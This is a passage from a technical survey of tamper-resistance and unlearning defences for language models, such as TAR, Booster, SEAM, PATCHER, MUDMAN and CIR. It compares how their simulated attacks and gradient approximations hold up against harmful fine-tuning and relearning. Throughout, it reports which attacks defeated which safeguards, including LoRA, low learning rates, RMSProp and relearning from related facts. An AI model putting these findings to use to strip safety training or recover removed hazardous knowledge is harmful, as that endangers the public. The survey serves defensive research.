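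The second stage consists of 750 outer updates. For each update, TAR copies the current weights and attacks the copy with 64 steps of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. The attacks use different training texts, and some switch from harmless to hazardous text at a random point.

TAR then updates the released weights $\theta$ using the safety gradient at the attacked weights $\phi_t$. This is the first-order approximation, which Tamirisa and colleagues call a straight-through estimator.

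A 64-step attack also passes through the endpoints of all the shorter attacks that start in the same way. TAR uses these intermediate points, for example every fourth one, which gives the safety gradient

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\phi_{4j}).$$

One simulation is used in place of sixteen separate attacks of 4 to 64 steps, although they are not independent. Their average length is 34 steps, so the effective horizon is shorter than $K=64$ suggests. TAR evaluates every point on the same held-out batch to reduce noise.

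For hazardous knowledge, the safety loss rewards high entropy, meaning the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. For refusals, it rewards a preference for refusing over complying.

The last term preserves the model's usefulness. It is the sum of the language-modelling loss on harmless text and the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations before the second stage. In the biosecurity experiments, the safety gradient had four times the weight of this term. With equal weights, accuracy after the attacks was higher (39.9% instead of 35.2%), but the model kept more of its general knowledge, scoring 62.5% instead of 54.7%.

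### TAR's results

The ICLR 2025 version of the paper tests TAR with up to 26 attacks per subject. All the attacks last 500 steps, and most fine-tune all the weights. The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions and, as a measure of general knowledge, accuracy on a broad test that leaves out the related subject.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier safeguard, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
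|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR withstood attacks almost eight times as long as those it simulated, but it considerably reduced the model's general knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and on hazardous questions only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But part of the protection comes from the attacks damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues note that wherever the attacks failed to recover hazardous knowledge, they also left the model with poor general knowledge.

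Biosecurity accuracy varied widely around the average. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left accuracy at 30% or below, while six raised it above 50%. Two of those six used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights and that the simulated attacks did not include. Two more used a schedule that repeatedly lowers the learning rate and resets it.

The remaining two attacks are the most informative about the horizon. Both used plain AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulations, and they brought accuracy back to 60% and 61%. The theoretical error depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which is 0.001 for these two attacks and 0.0013 to 0.0026 for the simulated ones. The same attack at ten times the rate has a product of 0.01, and it left accuracy at 25%. By this measure, the safeguard withstood an attack much longer than the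 simulated ones but failed against shorter ones, which a short horizon can't explain. The failure looks more like that of the image classifiers that resisted the step size used in training and failed at a smaller one. The chemical and cybersecurity models did not share this weakness, since the same low-rate attacks left their accuracy at 30% or below.

Durability also improved when the simulated attacks included two-phase attacks, which combine harmless and hazardous text. Average accuracy after all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, and accuracy after two-phase attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The simulated two-phase attacks lasted 64 steps and the real ones 500, so the improvement came from better coverage of attack types, with no change in $K$.

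TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning on 541 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Ten passes over those examples take about 170 steps at the batch size used in most of the attacks. Training again simulated 64 steps, but used only 100 outer updates and a different safety loss, so durability can vary widely at the same $K$.

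### Simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps

In the most direct test of the horizon among these experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues hardened models with $K=8$, 16, 32 and 64, then attacked each one for 1,000 steps with held-out biosecurity text. The attacker's loss always stayed on a high plateau before dropping. The plateau tended to be higher and last longer as $K$ increased.

This supports the view that a short simulation limits durability, but the comparison changes more than the horizon. With the same number of outer updates, a developer using $K=64$ runs eight times as many simulated steps as one using $K=8$ and collects more attacked points from each simulation.

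The plateau at $K=64$ lasted much longer than the simulation. In five repeats of a 1,000-step attack, which differed only in the order of the training data, the plateau held for about 500 steps, after which the loss varied considerably between runs. In another attack, the loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% for the correct next token. The same attack removed the protection of an earlier unlearning method, LLMU, in fewer than 20 steps.

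TAR's protection lasts longer than the simulated attack. Durability increased with $K$, as the short-horizon explanation predicts, but the protection did not become unreliable until roughly eight times $K$.

The paper's abstract originally said that attackers could not remove the safeguards in thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the published version says hundreds. After the first release, another group found that robustness at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier result to a software bug that overrode their random seeds, so that their test attacks repeated data orders already used during hardening. Some of the apparent durability beyond 500 steps therefore came from a match in data order between the simulated and test attacks, which was unrelated to their length.

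### A loss that protects only the first steps

A defence can fail to counter the later part of an attack even when the simulation includes it. Tamirisa and colleagues compared two outer losses over 750 outer updates. The first, used in MLAC, raises the attacker's cross-entropy (the usual language-modelling loss), with a cap to keep training stable. The second is the entropy loss used in TAR.

With the cross-entropy version, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first steps of the simulated attack, but it quickly fell and stayed low for the rest of the 64 steps. With the entropy version, hardening eventually kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. Both versions used 64 steps and the first-order approximation, so neither the number of steps nor the approximation can explain the difference between them.

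A high starting loss does not by itself hinder an attacker, because it may only provide a steeper gradient to descend. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the small-step expansion, which would have favoured the cross-entropy loss. An attack of 64 AdamW steps is probably too long and too uneven for the expansion to predict its outcome well.

The difference carried over to real attacks. After the attacks, an adapted version of MLAC scored 50.6% on biosecurity questions, compared with TAR's 35.2%, and also kept less general knowledge. However, the researchers had to change MLAC substantially to use it on large language models, so this is not a test of the original method.

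### Defences that look one step ahead

Several newer methods simulate a single harmful step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed theirs for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on uploaded data, some of which may be harmful. With $g$ for the gradient of the attacker's loss at $\theta$, Booster minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{att}}(\theta)-L_{\text{att}}\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right],$$

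where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on examples of refusals and $\rho$ is the length of the simulated step. The bracket is the progress that an attacker makes in one step. For small $\rho$ it is approximately $\rho\|g\|$, so Booster makes the attacker's loss flat around the released weights.

Booster drops the second-derivative term from its gradient, which leaves three ordinary gradient calculations per update. For this objective the omission does little harm when $\rho$ is small. Write $H$ for the Hessian of the attacker's loss. The approximate gradient of the bracket is

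$$\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta)-\nabla L_{\text{att}}\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\approx\rho\,H\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

which is also the exact gradient of $\rho\|g\|$. The reason is that the simulated step has a fixed length and already points in the steepest direction, so a slight turn hardly changes the result. Without the fixed length, the first-order approximation would recover only half of the leading term. The argument breaks down once $\rho$ times the curvature is comparable to $\|g\|$, which can happen late in training if Booster succeeds in making $\|g\|$ small.

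The single step is a more serious limitation, because the slope at step 100 depends on the curvature along the way as well as the slope at the start. If the loss curves upwards, the slope shrinks as the attack proceeds, so a small initial slope limits the total damage. If it curves downwards, the slope grows, and a curvature of −0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1 would make it grow by 5% per step under plain gradient descent. A defence that removed 99% of the initial slope would then delay the attacker by about 95 steps. Adam could cross such a region sooner, because it rescales small gradients to take steps of nearly normal size.

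Huang and colleagues report average harmfulness scores up to 17.26% lower than with Vaccine and up to 20.08% lower than with RepNoise, two earlier defences. Slowing the start of the attack can therefore help when harmful examples make up a small part of a customer's data.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from a broader objective, which is to keep the attacker's loss at $\theta$ only slightly higher than its lowest value within a distance $\rho$ of $\theta$. An exact solution would cover every attack that stays within that distance, however many steps it took. In practice, Antibody searches for the lowest point with one normalized gradient step, as Booster does. During hardening, the two methods differ only in the weight $\lambda$, which Antibody adjusts at each update so that the loss keeps getting flatter. With a constant weight, the update is identical to Booster's.

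Antibody also has a second part that reduces the influence of suspicious examples during the customer's fine-tuning. This works only if the company runs the fine-tuning itself, so it doesn't help once the weights are public. According to the paper, a fixed safeguard may fail under many fine-tuning steps or a high learning rate.

Some of the same researchers take a different route to slowing the attacker in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work had tried to slow attackers by raising the condition number $\kappa$ of the attacker's loss, the ratio of its highest curvature to its lowest. The new paper shows that a high condition number is not enough if the loss is still steep. Its main result assumes positive curvature everywhere and a learning rate in a suitable range. Write $e_t$ for the amount by which the attacker's loss after $t$ steps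 exceeds its minimum. Then

$$e_t\ge\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3t}e_0-c\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t-1-i)}\|\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi_i)\|^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and the curvatures. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, the first term guarantees that 74% of the initial excess remains after 100 steps and 5% after 1,000. The second term can cancel this guarantee if the attacker meets steep slopes anywhere along the path.

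The paper's method, BECON, penalizes the attacker's progress in one normalized step from the released weights $\theta$, giving extra weight to the examples whose loss changes most. It also tries to raise the condition number by comparing the sizes of gradients from different parts of a batch at $\theta$. The bound for step 100 depends on the gradients at steps 1 to 99, but BECON does not measure gradients at later steps, so it relies on the loss landscape there resembling the landscape at $\theta$.

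*CTRAP* (2025) keeps the single step but changes the defence's objective. It simulates one harmful update to get the weights $\theta'$. The outer loop then trains the model to collapse at $\theta'$, which means producing a fixed token whatever the prompt (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025, *Self-Destructive Language Models*). The released model works normally but should stop being useful if an attacker makes progress with harmful fine-tuning.

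In CTRAP's own tests, fine-tuning on harmful data lowered the attacker's loss while a measure of collapse rose sharply. Both changes were slower on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and the measure of collapse stayed low on harmless data. So a one-step objective can produce an effect that builds up over a longer run. But the objective has no term that keeps the model collapsed if the attacker continues for hundreds of steps, which might restore the model's abilities.

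### SEAM and finite differences

Wang and colleagues aim for the same kind of collapse with SEAM, which keeps second-derivative information. SEAM lowers the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients on harmful and ordinary data, so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. A step that helps the attacker then makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Two further terms in the objective raise the loss on harmful answers and train the model to refuse.

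The first-order approximation would reduce the gradient of this cosine to zero. The cosine is computed from gradients, so every term in its own gradient contains second derivatives, which the approximation drops. SEAM instead estimates the necessary Hessian-vector products from differences between gradients, much as Fallah and colleagues proposed for meta-learning.

With a short distance $\epsilon$ between the points at which SEAM computes the gradients, Wang and colleagues bound the error of the estimate by

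$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_a}{\|g_a\|}+\frac{M_b}{\|g_b\|}\right)+O(\epsilon^2),$$

where $M_a$ and $M_b$ limit how quickly the two Hessians change from place to place. A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces this error until rounding errors take over. The bound becomes looser if either gradient gets very small.

In an experiment with only the cosine term, $\epsilon=0.001$ worked well. When $\epsilon$ was 0.000001, or was 0.01 or more, either the model lost usefulness before any attack or the collapse was weaker. Inaccurate second derivatives can therefore make a defence worse even if its horizon stays the same, at least when the objective consists of gradients.

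SEAM does not simulate an attack. The cosine describes the effect of an infinitesimal first step, and the error bound concerns the accuracy of that description, so neither covers later steps. SEAM's effect still lasted through 250-step attacks. In one test, SEAM was trained on some categories of harmful data and attacked with others. After an attack at a learning rate of 0.00005, the average harmfulness score was 78.5% for the unprotected model and 1.5% for the SEAM model. At 0.0002, the SEAM model's harmfulness was zero, but its average score on general tests fell from 50.9% before the attack to 26.6%. Protection was weakest at the lowest rate, 0.00002, where harmfulness was 11.7% for the SEAM model and 27.1% for the unprotected model.

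The collapse depended on the cosine term, since removing it left general abilities largely intact under attack. It is unclear why a condition on the first step should last for 250 steps. The two gradients may stay opposed over a wide region around the released weights. Alternatively, a large early step may do lasting damage, which would fit the stronger results at high learning rates.

### Longer simulated attacks in PATCHER

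*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* gets around the cost of long simulations by running very few of them. Its method, PATCHER, alternates between attack and defence. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, the attack vector $\delta$. It then makes 1,000 defence updates on the loss

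$$\tfrac12L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary training loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. The vector stays fixed throughout these updates, so PATCHER is another first-order method. After 1,000 updates it simulates a new attack on the improved model.

Fifteen rounds require 4,500 simulated attack steps and 15,000 defence updates. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million simulated steps. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER ran for 2.25 hours. TAR took 2.50 hours, Booster 3.32 hours, and plain training on safe answers 1.00 hour.

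A comparison of reuse periods measured harmful compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, after a 2,000-step attack. Compliance was 8.8% when each vector was used for 200 updates, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000. Moderate reuse had little effect, as the paper's propositions suggest, but the reuse period in the main experiments was already long enough to weaken the defence.

PATCHER's comparison of simulated attack lengths is consistent with TAR's. The defence was weak with 50 simulated steps and improved quickly between 50 and 300, with diminishing gains beyond that. Training compute is less of a confounder here. If the other settings stayed at their defaults, going from 50 steps to 300 added 3,750 simulated steps to a run that already had 15,000 defence updates. But a longer attack also moves the weights further, so the defence trains against a larger displacement. Fifty steps at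 a higher learning rate might have produced a similar displacement and a similar benefit, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the distance.

The diminishing gains are some evidence that $K$ does not have to match $T$, since the real attack lasted 2,000 steps. The paper suggests that differences between the training and test data eventually matter more than the remaining gap in length. Other tests fit this explanation. As the real attack got longer, PATCHER's advantage over plain training stayed about the same, but it shrank when the attacker had more data. The advantage was also much smaller for attacks with ToxicDPO, a different collection of harmful answers.

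The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that each model complied with after the attack. The attacks in the first and last columns used data from BeaverTails, a dataset that PATCHER also used in training.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ToxicDPO | Llama3-8B, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 77.7% | 88.4% |
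| TAR | 91.2% | 97.0% | 80.8% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 71.4% | 56.4% |

PATCHER's developers ran all four defences themselves, and their TAR baseline may not be fair. They say it follows the official recipe for refusals, but they gave the safety gradient a weight of 4.0, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1 for refusals. They also cut the batch size of the simulated attacks from 64 to 4. With these settings, TAR did far worse than plain training on Qwen2.5-1.5B. TAR ran out of memory on Llama3-8B, so they tested the published TAR model instead, and it did better than plain training on two of three sets of prompts.

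PATCHER's lead over plain training also depends heavily on which language model scores the answers. The main experiments used Qwen3-Max. Under its scoring, harmful compliance after the BeaverTails attack, averaged over three sets of prompts, was 51% for plain training and 21% for PATCHER. When the researchers repeated the scoring with four other language models, PATCHER was still the safest under all of them, but its lead shrank from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6. PATCHER's results also varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs, so the experiments are weak evidence that 300 simulated steps are much better than none.

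Some attacks outside the simulated range were more successful. Harmful compliance rose to 44.9% when the attacker used RMSProp, an optimizer related to Adam, and fell to 4.0% with Muon. Raising the attacker's learning rate to five times the simulated one weakened the defence, but raising it to ten times weakened it less. This would be unexpected if only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered.

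### No comparison of first-order and exact gradients

None of the experiments described here compares first-order with exact meta-gradients at the same simulated length. TAR, Booster and PATCHER drop the second derivatives in every run. SEAM and BECON estimate some of them, but only for objectives measured at or next to the released weights. The experiments therefore can't show how much of a defence's failure comes from the missing derivatives.

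In experiments with TAR and PATCHER, a longer simulation helped even without the derivatives that first-order approximation drops. Lengthening the simulation from 8 to 64 steps improved TAR, and lengthening it from 50 to 300 steps improved PATCHER, with both methods using first-order gradients throughout. This is consistent with the theoretical bound, because a longer simulation removes one of the bound's two error terms.

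The missing comparison with exact gradients would be feasible for short attacks. Booster's exact gradient needs only one extra Hessian-vector product per update, and Kemaev and colleagues have already differentiated through eight steps of language-model training. The comparison would be much harder at TAR's scale because of the memory exact derivatives need.

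## Experiments on unlearning and the relearning of removed knowledge

Unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge, and relearning recovers that knowledge through further training. In a typical case, TAR's first stage alone reduced accuracy on biosecurity questions almost to chance, and fine-tuning attacks then restored most of the lost accuracy. Such failures may occur because the simulated attack is short, or because the knowledge never left the weights, in which case a more accurate inner loop might not help much. Researchers have tried unlearning with zero, one, and dozens of simulated attack steps.

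### Relearning as an inner loop

Ordinary unlearning minimizes $L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$. The first loss is low when the model does badly on the text to be removed, and the second is low when it keeps its other abilities. A developer who expects relearning should measure the first loss after the attack:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}\big(\phi_T(\theta)\big)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

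This is the hardening problem with the forget loss as the safety loss. Ordinary unlearning is the case $K=0$.

To measure relearning, researchers compare accuracy on the removed topic before unlearning ($A_0$), after unlearning ($A_u$) and after further training ($A_r$). The recovered fraction is

$$R=\frac{A_r-A_u}{A_0-A_u}.$$

In a typical example from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions in WMDP correctly. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. RMU, a method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, lowered the score to 28.7%. Relearning raised it to 54.6%, recovering 90% of the lost accuracy.

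If the attacker's training text contains the answers, a high score may only mean that the attacker taught them to the model. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a stricter test in 2024, which Xiao and colleagues use. The developer has the model unlearn a set of facts, the attacker trains it on 80% of them, and the researchers test it on the other 20%. Since the attacker never supplies the tested facts, any recovery must come mainly from knowledge still in the weights. A developer can reasonably aim for no recovery on this test, however long the attack, although no safeguard could prevent recovery by an attacker who has the missing facts and unlimited time.

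### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the training run with a small change $\delta$ to the weights. They assume that the attacker wants to raise the forget loss, which gives

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

For small $\rho$, the forget loss is approximately $L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is its gradient at $\theta$. The worst change is then a step of the maximum length along the gradient, $\delta^*=\rho\,g/\|g\|$, and the developer's forget term becomes

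$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*)\approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|.$$

The method therefore makes the forget loss both low and flat. It is named after sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that uses the same step to improve generalization.

The exact gradient contains second derivatives, but Fan and colleagues treat $\delta^*$ as a constant and compute an ordinary gradient at $\theta+\delta^*$. As in Booster, omitting the second derivatives has little effect when $\rho$ is small. If the forget loss is the negative of the attacker's loss, this method and Booster simulate the same step. The more serious limitation is again that the method simulates only one step ($K=1$).

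Fan and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B-beta, a language model with 7 billion weights. Their baseline was negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the text to be removed (the forget set) relative to the original model. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions after the model relearns from a few examples in the forget set. In the last row, random changes to the weights replace the worst-case step.

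| Unlearning method | No attack | 20 examples, one pass | 40 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, two passes | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 37% | 41% |
| NPO, random changes | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 54% | 58% |

The sharpness-aware model was the most robust overall, and its score on a test of general knowledge was only slightly lower (42% instead of 44%). But these attacks are very short, with at most 60 steps even at one example per step. The number of steps also doesn't fully determine an attack's effect. Training on 60 examples once takes the same amount of processing as training on 20 examples three times, but the first raised the sharpness-aware model's accuracy to 55% and the second to 41%.

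As with Antibody, an exact solution would cover every attack that stayed within a distance $\rho$ of the released weights, but real attacks move farther than that almost at once. Fan and colleagues set $\rho=0.01$. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by the learning rate, so with 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, it covers a distance of about 0.84, more than 80 times $\rho$. This step doesn't follow the steepest direction exactly, but any protection that remains after it depends on the loss staying flat well outside the region the developer tested.

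Enlarging the neighbourhood is not a simple remedy, because at $\rho=0.1$ the changes interfered with unlearning itself, while $\rho=0.001$ gave little protection. A distance limit also does not account for the path of a long run. Many small steps can follow a curved path to a region that cannot be predicted from the gradient at $\theta$, and the attacker's data determine that path.

### MUDMAN and dormant circuits

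In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a longer inner loop and suggest a different reason why it helps. MUDMAN copies the model and trains the copy, called the adversary, one step at a time on the text to be removed. After each step, it computes an unlearning gradient at the adversary's weights and applies it to the main model, again using the first-order approximation. From time to time, it replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model. Between copies, the adversary no longer follows an attack on the main model's current weights, but in early experiments this worked better than running a separate inner loop for each update.

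MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant size and applies disruption masking, which updates a weight only if the unlearning gradient has the same sign as the gradient that preserves the model's other abilities.

The researchers hypothesize that ordinary unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant without erasing them. If a neuron no longer fires on any of the hazardous text, backpropagation gives a zero gradient for the weights into and out of it, so further unlearning leaves them intact. Training the adversary reactivates the circuit, so the unlearning gradient can change its weights again.

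An attacker's gradient through the dormant neuron is also zero at first. The attacker has to change other parts of the network until the neuron fires again, and a simulated attack has to reach the same point to be useful. On this account, $K$ needs to be large enough for the simulated attack to expose the knowledge, but it doesn't need to approach $T$.

A variant that Sondej and colleagues rejected supports this view. They computed the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, where all the circuits were still active, and reused it without an adversary. This worked about as well as the full method early in unlearning, but the gradient later became outdated. The evidence is indirect because the experiments measured loss and accuracy after relearning rather than the activity of particular circuits.

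Sondej and colleagues compared the method with and without the adversary for unlearning Python code and biology text in models of 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights. The adversary tended to help, but for some combinations of model and data the method did as well or slightly better without it. The adversary clearly helped to lower the largest model's accuracy on WMDP. It didn't help when they tried to remove a tendency towards cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse.

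The MUDMAN paper reports that its method outperformed TAR by 40%. The comparison used a modified version of TAR with a single loop and no first stage, so the result doesn't apply to TAR as published. Disruption masking accounted for most of the difference, so the choice of weights to change mattered more than the simulated attack.

The relearning runs were too short to show much about the horizon. They lasted 120 to 300 forward and backward passes, or about 60 to 150 training steps. In the WMDP experiment, MUDMAN had 480 passes for unlearning and used about five per update, so the adversary could train for up to 96 steps. The real attack took about 120 steps. Because $K$ and $T$ may have been this close, a short horizon had little chance to cause a failure.

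The attacker also used plain gradient descent, which may have made relearning look harder than it is. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) introduces a method designed to slow relearning under gradient descent. When an attacker used Adam on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the method was about as vulnerable to relearning as existing methods.

### Update-Matched Unlearning

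A model can resist relearning simply because it has become bad at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trace part of this problem to a penalty that developers can apply after a simulated attack, which trains the model to answer harmless questions as it did before. The attack also causes some ordinary learning, and the penalty teaches the model to undo it.

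Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) runs 20 steps of relearning and records the change in the weights, $\Delta_k$, after 5, 10 and 20 steps. It adds each change both to the model in training and to a frozen copy of the model as it was after ordinary unlearning. It trains the model so that, with the change added, it still fails on the removed facts but matches the changed copy on everything else. UMU treats $\Delta_k$ as a constant, so it is a first-order method with $K=20$. It also gives each candidate model a short trial on a new task and releases one that learns well.

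The researchers tested UMU on facts about fictional authors, scoring how closely the model's answers matched the removed ones. The attacker trained on 10% of the available facts. All three models below are versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and both hardened models were selected using the same learning trial.

| Training method | Match with removed answers after relearning | Accuracy on a new task after learning it |
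|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Simulated attack, compared with unchanged copy | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Simulated attack, compared with changed copy (UMU) | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The two hardened models resisted relearning about equally well, but only UMU learned the new task better than the baseline. When Li and colleagues tripled the weight on preserving other abilities, the gap widened, with scores of 74.4% and 84.6%. Relearning scores should therefore be reported with a test of whether the model can still learn harmless material. TAR's biosecurity model passed such a test on economics texts.

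UMU's protection depends heavily on the unlearning method it builds on. With RMU on another model, Qwen3-4B, relearning raised the match from 14.6 to 89.1, close to the original model's 92.2. UMU lowered the match after relearning to 53.0, still more than half of the original model's. Li and colleagues report the worst result over several learning rates and numbers of passes but describe each attack by the share of the data it uses, so the ratio of $T$ to $K$ is unclear.

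### An implicit meta-gradient for image generators

Relearning can also happen by accident. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. They found that leading unlearning methods largely lost their effect after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. Their remedy, ResAlign, approximates the meta-gradient implicitly.

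It represents fine-tuning by a function known as the Moreau envelope,

$$M(\theta)=\min_\phi\Big[L_{\text{tune}}(\phi)+\frac{c}{2}\|\phi-\theta\|^2\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{tune}}$ is the fine-tuning loss. The minimizing $\phi$ stands for the fine-tuned model. This is the same penalized inner problem as in iMAML, so its meta-gradient shrinks in directions where fine-tuning would undo the developer's change, whereas a first-order method keeps those directions at full size. The two agree when $c$ is very large, which corresponds to very little fine-tuning.

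Like iMAML, the implicit formula requires a nearly solved inner problem and a strong enough penalty. First-order methods need neither and can use the endpoint of any optimizer. The penalty is more realistic here than for a determined attacker, because someone adapting an image generator to a personal style usually wants to keep its other abilities and stops early.

ResAlign also trains against a varied set of fine-tuning scenarios. It preserved safety better than earlier unlearning methods, but this could be due to the variety of scenarios as well as the implicit gradient.

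### Changing what unlearning removes

Two recent methods restrict which parts of the model's representations unlearning can change, without simulating an attack. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning damages general representations that many facts share. When they unlearned the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the update also weakened the corresponding fact about Madrid, by 84% as much. An attacker can then restore the removed facts by training on related ones, which repairs the shared representations.

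In 50 unlearning runs, relearning undid only the forgetting that took place after the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which this pattern held, so it may not carry over to other models.

CIR prevents the damage by filtering each update. The update to a weight matrix is a product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients coming back to it. Before multiplying them, CIR removes the average and the most common directions of variation from both, which leaves mainly what is specific to the fact.

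Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method of Xiao and colleagues, applies a similar filter to the unlearning loss. Their theory links it to the curvature analysis of simulated attacks. If the model's activations vary along direction $k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, an attack of $T$ steps recovers a fraction of about

$$1-e^{-b\sigma_k^2T}$$

of the change that unlearning made in that direction, where $b$ is a constant. This is the formula for the decay of a displacement under gradient descent, with $b\sigma_k^2$ in place of learning rate times curvature. If $b\sigma_k^2=0.01$, for example, 300 steps recover 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, they recover 3%, and the attacker needs 30,000 steps to reach 95%. MCU puts the forgetting into such low-variance directions. It thus aims for the durable directions that a long simulation would be looking for, without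 simulating anything.

Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out facts after 100 passes over the attacker's data, or 30 passes for a set of questions about the years of historical events. The base method, MLP Breaking, makes the outputs of certain layers on the removed text as different as possible from the original outputs.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
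| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| with CIR and sharpness-aware training | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

CIR contributes most of the improvement, and MCU helps little without it. Sharpness-aware training gave the best cybersecurity result when combined with CIR, but it didn't help when combined with NPO, where cybersecurity accuracy returned to 57.7%, compared with 57.1% for NPO alone. Flatness seems to help only if unlearning has already changed the right parts of the model.

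For the biosecurity questions, the attacker's model processes about 35,000 sentences in 100 passes. This is far more than the 60 examples Fan and colleagues used, although the attacker here trains on different facts from those in the test. Xiao and colleagues argue that even an unlimited attack of this kind could not restore the low-variance directions, because these directions encode details of individual examples and the gradients from other examples cancel out. The argument does not cover an attacker who has the removed facts.

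### Missing knowledge or missing approximations

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

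| Method | Simulated attack during training | Relearning budget in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | One step of fixed length | Up to 60 examples once, or 20 examples three times |
| MUDMAN | Up to 96 steps in the WMDP test | 120 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| UMU | 20 steps | 10% or 30% of the available facts |
| CIR | None | 100 passes over the data |
| MCU | None | 100 passes, or 30 for the years of events |
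| Filtering of pretraining data | None | Up to 10,000 steps |

Leaving out the approximations is not enough to make unlearning last. Filtering and CIR, the methods with the longest tests, have no simulated attack, so they have no short horizon and no missing second derivatives. But RMU, NPO and MLP Breaking have no simulated attack either, and relearning largely reverses them. Filtering differs from these three in that the knowledge is absent, and CIR in that it changes representations specific to the removed facts. MUDMAN's results are consistent with this, since choosing which weights to change mattered more than having an adversary.

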